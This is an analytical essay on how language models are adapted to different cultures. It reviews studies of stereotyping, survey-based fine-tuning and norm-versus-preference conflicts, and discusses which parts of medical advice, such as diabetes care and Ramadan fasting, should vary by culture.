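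Testing can be circular too. To evaluate CultureRL, GPT-4o compared open-ended answers from the two kinds of trained model, and was given the same set of norms that the rewards came from. It mostly chose CultureRL's answers. This shows that the training achieved its aim, but not that Iraqis or Brazilians would prefer the answers. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) separates training from testing somewhat better, because it generates training data from social and cultural norms and then tests on the World Values Survey. It also gives the model real respondents' demographic details, not just a country. A more direct safeguard would be to have people from the community read a sample of the training answers before training.

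### One model per culture or one for all

CultureLLM's separate models improved on GPT-3.5 by 8.1%, while its joint model improved on it by a little more than 4%. Li, Sitaram and colleagues suspect that data from different cultures interfered with each other. The newer studies mostly favour joint training. CultureSPA's joint model scored 67.29 and its separate models 66.75, although the separate models did better when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. CultureRL's joint model matched the survey better than the separate models did, and performed about as well as them on the other two measures.

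Xu and colleagues suggest that a joint model learns how cultures relate to one another. A simpler explanation is that CultureRL's joint model trained on more examples, since it had 4,500 questions and each separate model had 500. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same number of examples.

Cost is rarely a reason to choose separate models. Nine CultureLLM models cost only $54 to train, at $6 each, but the developer then has to test all nine for offensive answers, medical errors and lost knowledge, and repeat the work whenever a better base model comes out. A joint model needs only one round of training, though the developer still has to check it for every culture. Joint models can also be expensive to run. CALM is a single model whose internal components, called experts, specialise in different aspects of communication. It has almost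 33 billion parameters and needs more than 67 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than most small clinics have.

The choice matters most for people who belong to several cultures. Suppose the mother's child moved from Oaxaca to Los Angeles 20 years ago. With separate models, the software has to load either the Mexican or the American one, perhaps based on a surname or phone number. Both may fit poorly, since the child could hold Mexican views about caring for parents and American ones about how openly a doctor should speak. Averaging the two models would not help, because it would produce a compromise on both subjects.

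A joint model can at least receive a prompt that describes both parts of this background. But CultureLLM, CultureSPA and CultureRL label each training example with a single culture, so their joint models aren't trained to combine cultures. CALM's experts handle features such as how much people leave unsaid and how they address one another, which might suit a mixed background better than one model per country. But CALM is also trained to represent texts from the same culture more similarly than texts from different cultures, and texts from a family that lives in two cultures would belong to both groups.

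## When matching the group misrepresents the person

A person with a single cultural background can also differ from most people who share it. Suppose most older women in the mother's part of Oaxaca want their families to decide about treatment, but she wants to decide for herself. A model given only her age, schooling and region will probably get her preference wrong. It could still score well on cultural alignment, because most tests compare a model's answers with a community's average or most common answer.

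Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, compared models' answers with those of individuals instead. They sampled 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five on each of 11 subjects. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, the model had no information about the user and answered from its "general perspective". In the second, it received the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and was told to tailor its answers to the user. In the third, it read a conversation in which a simulated user with the same attributes asked for advice about a career or investments, and then answered from that user's perspective.

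### Fit and homogenisation

The researchers compared the model's 55 answers for each user, mᵤ, with the respondent's real answers, hᵤ. Their measure of individual fit is the average correlation between the two lists:

fit = (1/n) Σ r(mᵤ, hᵤ)

Here n is the number of users, and r is 1 when the model's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly as the person's do. Some questions use a scale from 1 to 4 and others from 1 to 10, so a model can probably get some of this correlation just by giving bigger numbers on the longer scales.

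The second measure is the homogenisation rate:

rate = (1/n) Σ 1[‖mᵤ − c‖ < ‖hᵤ − c‖]

The centre of the user's group, c, is the median answer to each question among real respondents in that group, such as people of the same age. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model's answers are closer to the centre than the person's own answers, and 0 otherwise. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate separately for groups based on each of the six attributes, then averaged the rates.

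Suppose three people in a group answer a question with 2, 5 and 8, and a model answers 5 for all of them. The group's centre is also 5. The model is closer to the centre than the first and third people, who are each three points away, so both count towards the rate. The second person's answer is at the centre, so the model can't be closer and she doesn't count. The rate is 2/3, or 67%.

As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another randomly chosen member of the group. Either person is equally likely to be closer to the group's centre, so the replacement is closer about 50% of the time. They interpret a rate above 50% for a model as systematic stereotyping.

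### What a profile changed

The dialogue column for fit gives the career conversations first and the investment conversations second.

| Model | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, dialogue | Rate, profile | Rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486, 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527, 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593, 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
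| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603, 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575, 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532, 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539, 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

In tests from March 2026, a profile raised GPT-5.1's fit from 0.584 to 0.613. For 80.8% of users, the model's answers were closer to the group's centre than the users' own answers were. Four other models also fit better with a profile and gave answers closer to the group's centre for more than half of users. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve average accuracy by replacing the individual with a demographic prototype.

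They used a permutation test to check whether the pull was towards people's own groups. For each attribute, they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so that a 60-year-old might count as a 20-year-old, and recalculated the rate each time. If the real rate exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones, they treated the pull as demographic and not a coincidence. GPT-5.1 met this threshold on all six attributes, as did four of the other models.

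The test shows that these models used the profile, but not that they used it badly, because the best possible predictions from the same six facts would also pass.

### Why a good guess lies near the centre

Suppose a group's answers to a question have a mean of μ and a variance of σ². A model has to guess the answer of one member and knows only which group that person belongs to. If it guesses g, its expected squared error is

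σ² + (g − μ)²

This error is smallest when the guess g for every member equals the group's average, μ. A model that instead answered like a randomly chosen member, as in the human baseline, would reproduce the group's diversity, but its expected squared error would be 2σ², twice the minimum. For the three people who answered 2, 5 and 8, always guessing 5 gives an average squared error of 6, while drawing at random from their answers gives 12.

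So a good forecaster should have a homogenisation rate well above 50%. Over 55 questions, the rate should approach 100%, because hardly anyone gives the typical answer to all of them. Therefore, GPT-5.1's 80.8% is weak evidence of bias by itself. The profiles also left out a lot, including the user's country. They gave only the continent, so "Europe" covered both Serbia and Germany.

Giving a model more information about a person reduces its pull toward the typical answer but does not remove it. If a model's best guesses correlate with people's real answers at 0.5, the guesses should vary only half as much as the answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that simulated people based only on demographics clustered around the typical answer, and that they became more varied when the model also received a real person's answers to other survey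 questions.

Zhong and colleagues' best argument against this innocent explanation comes from Qwen2.5 7B. Adding a profile made its answers fit people worse, yet its rate was 69.4%, so the pull towards the centre can't have been a side effect of greater accuracy. This shows that the pull sometimes brings no benefit. But an attempt at a good guess can also fail, and for this model the permutation test found a demographic effect for only three of the six attributes.

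### Leaving the centre without finding the person

Replacing the profile with a dialogue cut GPT-5.1's rate from 80.8% to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that evidence about the individual in a conversation counteracts the group stereotype. If so, the answers should have fitted people better, but GPT-5.1's fit fell from 0.584 with no information to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment conversations. Three other models also did worse after either kind of dialogue than with no information.

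This is probably because the conversations contained no new facts about the respondents. GPT-5 played the user and invented the conversations from the demographic profiles. If it made a 57-year-old Serbian clerk ask bluntly which short course would raise his pay fastest, it invented that bluntness without knowing how the real man talks. Such details can move a model's answers away from the group's centre, but there is no reason to expect them to move the answers towards the real person's.

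The rate can't detect this difference. In the example of three people, a model could answer 9 for the person who said 2, 1 for the person who said 8, and 5 for the third. Its first two answers would be further from the centre than those people's own answers, and its rate would be a perfect 0%, although it would be wrong by seven points about two of the three people. In the real data, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate with a profile and also the worst fit. When asked after the investment conversation how much confidence the Serbian clerk had in elections, it chose "a great deal" but explained that it would rate his confidence as "none at all".

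The instructions also differed between conditions, with the model told to adopt the user's perspective in the dialogue prompt and to give a personalised response in the profile prompt. In a test with 200 users, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 85.1% after one turn of a career conversation to 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM, which do contain evidence about real people. Answers moved further from the centre in three of the four models tested. However, the researchers measured only this distance, not whether the answers came closer to what those people believed.

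In another experiment, they added statements based on users' real survey answers, such as "this user strongly values family", to GPT-5.1's profiles. The rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements reinforced the stereotype, because values are related to demographics. But the statements may have made the guesses more accurate and less erratic, which can also raise the rate. Without a measure of fit, either explanation is possible.

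### Errors that missing information does not explain

The gap between groups' answers is more informative than the homogenisation within each group. If a model made the best possible guesses from a profile, its answers for older and younger people would differ, on average, as much as their real answers do. Zhong and colleagues calculated the ratio of the model's gap to the real gap, so a ratio of 1 means that the two are equal. With profiles, the ratio was 1.77 for QwQ and about 1.4 or higher for DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen2.5 models. These four models exaggerated the differences between groups, which fits the ordinary meaning of stereotyping. GPT-5.1's ratio was 0.95, so its high homogenisation rate looks more like a result of limited information than stereotyping.

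*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. The higher share could mean that models exaggerate the gap between conservatives and liberals, that they understate the variation within each group, or both. If a model gave every conservative the real conservative average and every liberal the real liberal average, politics would explain all of the variation in its answers, even though the gap between the groups was exactly right.

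Models can also make little use of a detailed profile. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. Each description included up to 20 details, such as age, income, education and political orientation. Within each country, the models' answers had almost no relation to the individual respondents' own answers. The models relied mainly on the country's name. Adding it to a short description raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, while further personal details brought no consistent improvement.

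Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave models eight of a person's earlier survey answers, along with that person's demographic profile, a stranger's profile or no profile. They tested 11 open models on two American surveys, and GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on one of them. The person's own profile did little to improve predictions of individual answers. When they shuffled the profiles, the predicted differences between groups mostly followed the label in the prompt rather than the person whose answers the model had seen.

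A sensible forecaster would also react somewhat to a false label, so the errors the models made even with the correct profile are stronger evidence of a problem. The models preserved differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or even reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. A lack of information about individuals shouldn't reverse a real difference between groups. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin.

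The profiles also put privacy at risk. In one of the surveys, the eight answers alone singled out 18% of respondents and four demographic facts alone singled out 0.1%, but together they singled out 90%. A clinic that added a patient's ethnicity and religion to her earlier answers might therefore make her much easier to identify while learning almost nothing more about her wishes.

### Training towards the most common answer

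Fine-tuning on survey data can push a model further towards typical answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured this in six small open models in *Aligned but Flattened*. They trained each model on 20 respondents per country and tested it on 80 others, using answers to 31 World Values Survey questions from 14 countries. Each prompt described a respondent by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

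The researchers used one measure of similarity for two purposes. If a question has k ordered options, the similarity of answers a and b is

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

On a four-point scale, neighbouring answers have a similarity (S) of 0.67. For questions whose answers have no order, S is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the answer of the real person it is imitating. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

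Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points and reduced diversity in all six models. The table shows each model before and after training on all 14 countries. The last column gives the number of different options the model chose.

| | Diversity | Chose the most common human answer | Options chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.06 → 1.51 |
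| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.31 → 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| People | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

After training, some of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer. But part of the gap between models and people comes from the method. The human figure of 37.9 includes ordinary disagreement between individuals as well as differences between countries, so even a perfect forecast of each country's typical answer would produce a lower figure. The researchers also recorded only each model's most probable answer. If a model had learned that 60% of a group agree and 40% disagree, its recorded answer would be "agree" every time, and the results would wrongly suggest that it had not learned the minority view.

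This matters more to a developer than to a user, who normally sees one answer and would get the majority's view either way. A model that still represents the minority's view can report it when asked how opinion divides, while one that has lost it would need retraining to do so.

On one question, about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models collapsed to "do not trust very much" for everyone. The models would have scored better on the study's own measure by giving the majority's answer, because an option chosen by more than half of people has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the models defaulted to a safe middle option close to most other answers.

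Zhang and colleagues also looked at the group of Nigerians whom the models matched worst. Training on all 14 countries lowered alignment with this group in three models and raised it in the other three. When the researchers left the United States and Australia out of the training data, alignment fell in all six, so removing Western respondents did not protect this poorly represented group. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, and training with rewards or preferences may have different effects.

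### When a person and a norm conflict

These experiments score a model on how well it guesses what a person thinks. But in many conversations the user has already said what they want. *Whose Norms?* tests whether models take this into account, using PACT, a collection of situations in which a personal preference conflicts with a cultural norm. For example, a guest in Japan would like to keep their shoes on in a home where people expect visitors to remove them. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

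The researchers took the norms from two existing collections and had GPT-4o write a plausible conflicting preference for each. They varied the age, gender and country of the two people involved, which produced 318,720 cases. The cases have three configurations, which differ in who wants what. The last column gives the average for larger open models (24 to 70 billion parameters).

| Configuration | The person acting wants | The other person wants | Models allowed the preference |
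|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The personal option | The norm | 1.9% |
| C2 | The norm | The personal option | 8.7% |
| C3 | The personal option | The personal option | 26.2% |

The last row is the most worrying because the models chose the norm about three times out of four even though neither person wanted to follow it. Other people who were present may have influenced these choices, and the test offered no compromise, such as talking it over. Even so, a model that behaved this way in the diabetes case could tell a mother and daughter to let the eldest son decide when both would rather he didn't.

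Smaller models differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference in 34% of cases from one source collection and 45% from the other, while Mistral 7B did so in less than 1% of either. The source collection made more difference for DeepSeek 7B, which allowed the preference in 24% of cases from the first and 2% from the second, and for OLMo 2 7B, which went from 3% to 21%. A model's deference to norms therefore depends partly on how the scenario is written. An instruction to balance norms and preferences made little difference, except in DeepSeek, where it raised the share by almost eight percentage points.

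The seriousness of the reason behind a preference barely affected whether models allowed it. On average, models allowed preferences based on serious concerns, such as health, safety or privacy, 23.5% of the time, and those based on minor convenience 24.4% of the time. The subject of the preference mattered more. Models allowed preferences about taste, style or identity 29.9% of the time, and those about comfort or habit 18.5% of the time. These categories are rough because the reasons were sorted by keyword, but a medical assistant should give serious concerns clearly more weight than minor ones.

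Country had an effect of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models gave personal preferences more weight in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. They were strictest when both people came from the same country, and allowed foreigners more freedom. So a Pakistani woman who wanted to depart from a Pakistani custom would tend to get less support than a visitor who wanted the same thing. Some of these differences may reflect the norms themselves, since the collections contain different customs for different countries.

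### What people chose

The researchers also put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and collected 4,098 judgments. Participants said what they would personally do and what most people would consider appropriate. Brazilians chose the personal option 42.1% of the time for themselves, but only 30.0% of the time when judging what most people would consider appropriate. South Africans chose it less often for themselves (33.9%) than when judging what most people would consider appropriate (41.1%).

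A model that relied on Hofstede's individualism scores would have predicted these choices wrongly. Of the five countries, the United States has the highest score, at 91, and Brazil has the lowest, at 38. Yet Americans were the least likely to choose the personal option for themselves, at 22.9%, and Brazilians were the most likely. The scenarios were about everyday etiquette, and an individualistic person can still prefer to be polite.

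Models often picked the option that most participants chose, but they were poor at predicting which situations divide people. To measure this, the researchers calculated agreement for each scenario as the share of people who chose the more popular option, so if 70% follow the norm, human agreement is 0.7. They asked each model to answer as 20 different personas and calculated its agreement the same way. If 19 personas follow the norm, the model's agreement is 0.95.

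If a model captured which customs people dispute, its personas would agree less on the scenarios where humans agree less. The highest correlation between persona agreement and human agreement was only 0.24, from GPT-5.4 mini. Small samples make the human figures noisy, so even an excellent model would fall short of 1. But the personas also disagreed too rarely, with agreement among a model's personas averaging 90.7% on the question of what they would personally do. When a custom is disputed, a model has good reason to ask what the user wants, but answers this uniform don't show which customs are disputed.

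### Predicting a person's values from their other statements

If demographics reveal so little about individuals, a person's own statements might reveal more. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned World Values Survey answers into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death". They gave models between 50 and 200 of a person's statements and asked them to choose that person's position on 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people. These are the results for the simpler version, which reduced most questions to a choice between two sides:

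| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% |
| The majority view among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task, 200 statements | 74.7% |

After reading 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that ignores the person. On a harder version with finer choices, it was right 35.6% of the time with the statements and 40.7% with demographics instead. The statements did contain useful information, since a simple method that looked for respondents with similar answers was right 73.7% of the time, and a much smaller model did slightly better after training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may use such statements better without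 special training.

Jiang and colleagues made a fairer comparison of the two kinds of information by training Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of examples with either demographics or value statements. With demographics, the model was right about 67% of the time, only slightly more often than a rule that gives everyone the world's most common answer. With value statements, it was right about 73% of the time, so the statements helped it considerably more than the demographics did.

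Training on data from people around the world also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between regions. Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points in South America, where the untrained model had done worst, compared with 12.5 in Oceania. The model trained on data from all regions matched or beat those trained on a single continent, even for people from that continent. A developer who wants to predict individual Mexicans' values may therefore do better with data from all regions than from Latin America alone.

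Even the best model was wrong about one choice in four, and no patient will give a clinic's chatbot 200 statements about her values. The survey's questions are also general, and people's answers to such questions barely predicted their priorities in Re3Culture's concrete cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest having models choose their questions interactively to learn more from fewer answers. For the mother in Oaxaca, the most informative question would be who she wants to decide about her tablets.

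## Which parts of a medical answer should vary with culture

The mother's tablets will act on her body in the same way no matter who decides about them, but much of the rest of a good answer depends on where she lives and what she wants. It helps to separate a medical answer into four layers: the biology, the guidelines and care available locally, the patient's goals and practices, and the wording.

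| Layer | In the mother's case | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | What the tablets do, and what high blood sugar does over the years | New evidence, or facts about her body, such as kidney disease |
| Guidelines and availability | Which tablet doctors try first, and which ones the clinic stocks | The country and clinic where she gets care |
| Goals and practices | Eating with her family, seeing a healer, choosing who decides | What she says she wants |
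| Wording | Spanish or Zapotec, how much detail, how directly to put it | What she understands and wants to know |

The American Diabetes Association's advice on food already sets fixed goals that people can meet with different foods. *Facilitating Positive Health Behaviors and Well-being to Improve Health Outcomes* (2025), a chapter of its standards of care for 2026, recommends at least 14 grams of fibre per 1,000 calories and less than 2,300 milligrams of sodium a day. It sets no ideal share of calories from carbohydrate, protein or fat. One simple method is to fill half the plate with non-starchy vegetables, a quarter with protein and a quarter with carbohydrate, which in Oaxaca might mean cactus, beans and maize tortillas. The chapter recommends wholegrain versions of common foods, or attention to portion size where those versions don't suit the culture.

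The layers can affect one another, so a choice that looks like a matter of taste can carry a medical risk. If the mother gave up tortillas and every other starchy food, for example, she could be in danger if she takes diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors. In people who take them, very low-carbohydrate diets can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A model needs to check which drugs she takes before it approves the diet.

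The right answer can also vary by place for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024), in *AfriMed-QA*, collected about 15,000 medical questions from 16 African countries. They point out that some communities may have to vaccinate children earlier or later because of access problems, and that treatment depends on the drugs and equipment available. Disease rates also differ. Suppose an infection causes 20% of fevers in one district and 1% in another, and that a certain rash appears in 80% of patients with the infection and 10% of those with other fevers. Among 1,000 feverish patients in the first district, 160 have the infection and the rash, and 80 have the rash for another reason, so a patient with the rash has a 67% chance of having the infection. In the second district, 8 have the infection and the rash, and 99 have the rash for another reason, so the chance is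 about 7%. Doctors in the two districts should therefore suspect different causes for the same fever and rash.

### The case for the same answer everywhere

Bui and colleagues use the term "consistency" for the view that a medical answer should not change with the language of the question. Its supporters argue that medical knowledge comes from a shared body of international research, and that a wrong or incomplete answer can kill.

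Differences between models' answers in different languages strengthen this argument. Health information online is often worse in other languages than in English, so a model that gives a different answer in Turkish may be giving a worse one. In one experiment that Bui and colleagues review, GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe when asked in Chinese than in English, and their Chinese answers were more stigmatising. Nobody had decided that Chinese speakers needed different advice. A developer who accepts such differences as cultural could excuse poor care for people who don't write in English.

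But somebody still has to choose which answer to repeat everywhere. Researchers who test for consistency often translate an exam from one country and keep its answers. Two of the datasets in the review contain questions from a Spanish medical licensing exam, with the Spanish doctors' answers used in four languages and no input from doctors in other countries. The researchers took this approach mostly because medical data are scarce in many languages. A model that followed the guidelines of the reader's own country could lose marks on such a test.

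### The case for adaptation

Supporters of adaptation can accept all the biology and still object to giving everyone the same answer. For example, the American and German-language guidelines on osteoporosis draw on the same research and aim to find the same patients, those whose fracture risk is high enough to need treatment. But they use different risk tools, because the people who write guidelines also respond to local resources, social conditions and their own preferences.

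Models do not reliably make these adjustments on their own. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT often failed to give the right advice on bowel cancer screening for the user's country. They also cite evidence that models default to biomedical treatments where local health systems would recommend something else, and that scoring rubrics based on American practice can penalise sound local advice.

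This argument supports adapting to the place of care more than to the language of the question. A Turkish speaker in Munich needs the German guideline explained in Turkish. Someone from Oaxaca who has moved to Los Angeles needs to know what an American clinic will offer and what it will cost. According to Bui and colleagues, neither advocates of adaptation nor their opponents have tested whether the answers they prefer lead to better decisions or better health.

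### What 348 professionals preferred

Bui and colleagues asked 170 medical professionals, 121 language-technology researchers and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between two positions on whether the language of a question should influence the answer. The first was that it should not, and that the answer should rest only on current science. The second was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to.

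The researchers then gave the same question to 11 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. They told each model to answer as a member of one of the professions in one of the countries, and repeated every combination 20 times in English, German and Spanish. The table shows the share who chose the same answer for every language.

| | People | Models imitating them |
|---|---|---|
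| Anthropologists | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| Language-technology researchers | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Medical professionals | 53.7% | 83.6% |

In every country, at least three-quarters of the anthropologists favoured adaptation. The other two professions were divided. Among medical professionals, 57% chose adaptation in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany, and only the German group differed significantly from an even split. However, with 50 or 60 people in a group, a majority below about 65% is not statistically significant. Some of the groups that appear divided may therefore have a modest majority.

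The models overstated medical professionals' support for consistency by 30 percentage points and missed the differences between countries. A developer who consulted simulated doctors would wrongly conclude that the profession nearly agreed on the question. Some models also gave unstable answers when the researchers assigned them no profession. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, chose adaptation in all 20 English runs and all 20 German runs, but consistency in all 20 Spanish runs.

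The human results are only a rough guide to what practising doctors think. Many participants came from Prolific, and the medical group included people still in training, some of whom expected to graduate as late as 2030. All three countries are also rich and Western.

A bigger problem is that the survey question offered only two positions, and the one for adaptation tied medical practice to the language in which the model was asked. Participants who wanted the German guideline for everyone in Germany, whatever their preferred language, had no good option. Of the 44 participants who added a relevant comment, 13 mainly said that the medical content should stay the same but the way it is communicated could change. Eight objected that language and culture are different things, and seven worried that adaptation would introduce harmful bias. The professions may therefore disagree less about actual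 answers than the percentages suggest.

### Cost, distance and family

In the survey, experts answered questions about principles. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) instead reports how ordinary people and professionals described what happens when someone gets ill. In May and June 2024, the researchers held eight workshops with 108 people in Peru and Argentina and among Latin American migrants in London and Cardiff. Participants looked at simple drawings of people talking and invented stories about the health problem in each, which let them use their own experience without revealing it. They then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo that played a character from their story.

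Peters and colleagues wanted to find places where a chatbot might misunderstand a culture. When participants described what keeps people from getting care, they talked most about money: the cost of medicine, the cost of travel to the clinic, and the wages lost by missing work. Distance came next, followed by pharmacies without supplies and clinics without doctors or appointments. Participants also brought up beliefs. A professional in Lima mentioned people who turn to a grandmother for medicinal herbs, or who have an egg passed over them after a fright. The researchers concluded that in practice, culture can't be separated from economics, politics, geography and local logistics.

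The family's role depended partly on values and partly on how clinics work. One woman in Lima said that staff turn away older people who come alone, asking whether they have no children. A model that respected an old woman's independence and told her to go by herself might send her on a wasted journey. In Huancayo, in the Peruvian Andes, participants described young wives who live with their husbands' parents. The older generation gave birth at home and may see no need for a health centre, so a model that deferred to the family might help keep a pregnant woman from care she wants.

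Patients in the same city also differed in how much they wanted to know, so a model that set its directness by country would not suit all of them. A professional in Córdoba, Argentina, said that some want to hear everything, while others ask the doctor only to tell them what to do.

Participants wanted help such as advice on where to go and which tests to ask for, recipes using affordable local products, and a service that works over WhatsApp with a weak connection. Some insisted that a chatbot should not diagnose or prescribe. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own contacts, and the workshops can't show how common each problem is or whether a chatbot would solve it. But they do give developers reason to check bus fares and pharmacy stocks before adding facts about folk beliefs. A plan that requires a weekly blood test may fail for the mother in Oaxaca because of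 the journey, even if she agrees with the plan.

### Does adaptation help when people provide the care?

Health workers have adapted care to patients' cultures for decades, and researchers have compared the results with those of ordinary care. In 1999, the public-health researcher Ken Resnicow and colleagues distinguished surface adaptation from deep adaptation. As Peters and colleagues describe it, surface adaptation changes the language and the concepts, while deep adaptation also takes account of social and historical factors. For example, a Spanish leaflet with a picture of tortillas is a surface adaptation. A diabetes class that includes the relatives who cook, fits around the harvest and addresses why people distrust the clinic is a deep adaptation.

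County Health Rankings' *Culturally adapted health care*, an American review of the research, finds "strong evidence" that adapted care improves health. Adapted diabetes programmes improved blood sugar and knowledge of the disease more than usual care did. The review also reports better mental health, better understanding of asthma and more cancer screening. It doesn't give effect sizes, so it can't show whether the typical improvement in blood sugar is large enough to prevent complications. It also says researchers still need to find out whether the effects are large enough to narrow health gaps between groups.

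The comparison with usual care also does not show that culture made the difference. The diabetes programmes worked best when they had local health workers, affordable and acceptable food choices, flexible arrangements and smaller demands on patients' time. Cash, glucose monitors or healthy snacks also improved blood sugar in the short term and kept people in the programmes. Effects seemed strongest where people had little access to diabetes education, so some patients may have benefited mainly from getting any education at all. Vouchers may similarly help Latina women with low incomes get breast screening by paying for it.

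Psychotherapy research offers a better comparison because both groups of patients receive treatment. According to County Health Rankings, therapy adapted to a patient's own understanding of an illness improves psychological functioning more than standard therapy. This supports Kleinman's advice to ask for the patient's explanatory model and suggests that deep adaptation can improve a treatment that already works.

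Nearly all this care came from people, often bilingual health workers whom patients could see again. The closest example to a chatbot is a web-based cognitive behavioural therapy programme for Spanish speakers in New Haven, Connecticut, which reduced drug and alcohol use. A chatbot can translate a leaflet and suggest familiar dishes far more cheaply than a clinic can, but it cannot drive the mother to an appointment or lend her a glucose monitor. This practical help may account for much of the benefit.

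### A patient who intends to fast in Ramadan

Suppose a 68-year-old man called Yusuf writes, "I have type 2 diabetes and take gliclazide. I will be fasting in Ramadan, as I do every year. How should I take my tablets?" He has stated his plan, so the model doesn't need to infer his religion. He will not eat, drink or swallow tablets between dawn and sunset for 29 or 30 days.

The physical effects of fasting don't depend on the reasons for it. Gliclazide, which Amina's mother takes, is a sulfonylurea. In *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes* (Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026), an expert panel from Arab countries names sulfonylureas and intensive insulin as the treatments with the higher risk of low blood sugar during Ramadan. Large meals after sunset can raise blood sugar too much, and a day without water can cause dehydration.

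Current guidance is more specific. More than 150 million Muslims have diabetes, according to IDF's *14th DaR Conference presents updated Ramadan Guidelines and Risk Calculator* (2025). IDF is the International Diabetes Federation, which works on fasting with an alliance of diabetes associations called Diabetes and Ramadan (DAR). The updated calculator, which Afandi, Suliman and colleagues, in *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting*, describe, adds up points for risks such as pregnancy, earlier episodes of low blood sugar, frailty and long fasting hours. It pairs the medical advice at each level of risk with religious guidance:

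| Total score | Medical advice | Religious guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (low) | Fasting is generally safe with a medical check, close monitoring and perhaps a change of drugs | Fasting is obligatory unless it causes physical hardship or the patient needs food, drink or medicine |
| 3.25 to 6 (moderate) | Safety is uncertain; monitor strictly and adjust drugs carefully | Fasting is preferable, but health concerns can excuse the patient after talking to a doctor |
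| Above 6 (high) | Fasting is unsafe, and doctors strongly advise against it | Islamic rulings support an exemption |

Suppose Yusuf is mildly frail, which adds 2.5 points, and has never been taught about fasting with diabetes, which adds 1. If his other answers add 3 points, he scores 6.5 and is at high risk. If his clinic offers a course on fasting and he attends it, his score falls to 5.5, which is moderate risk. Using a continuous glucose monitor would also lower his score by 0.5. So what his clinic provides can change both the medical advice he gets and the religious guidance that goes with it.

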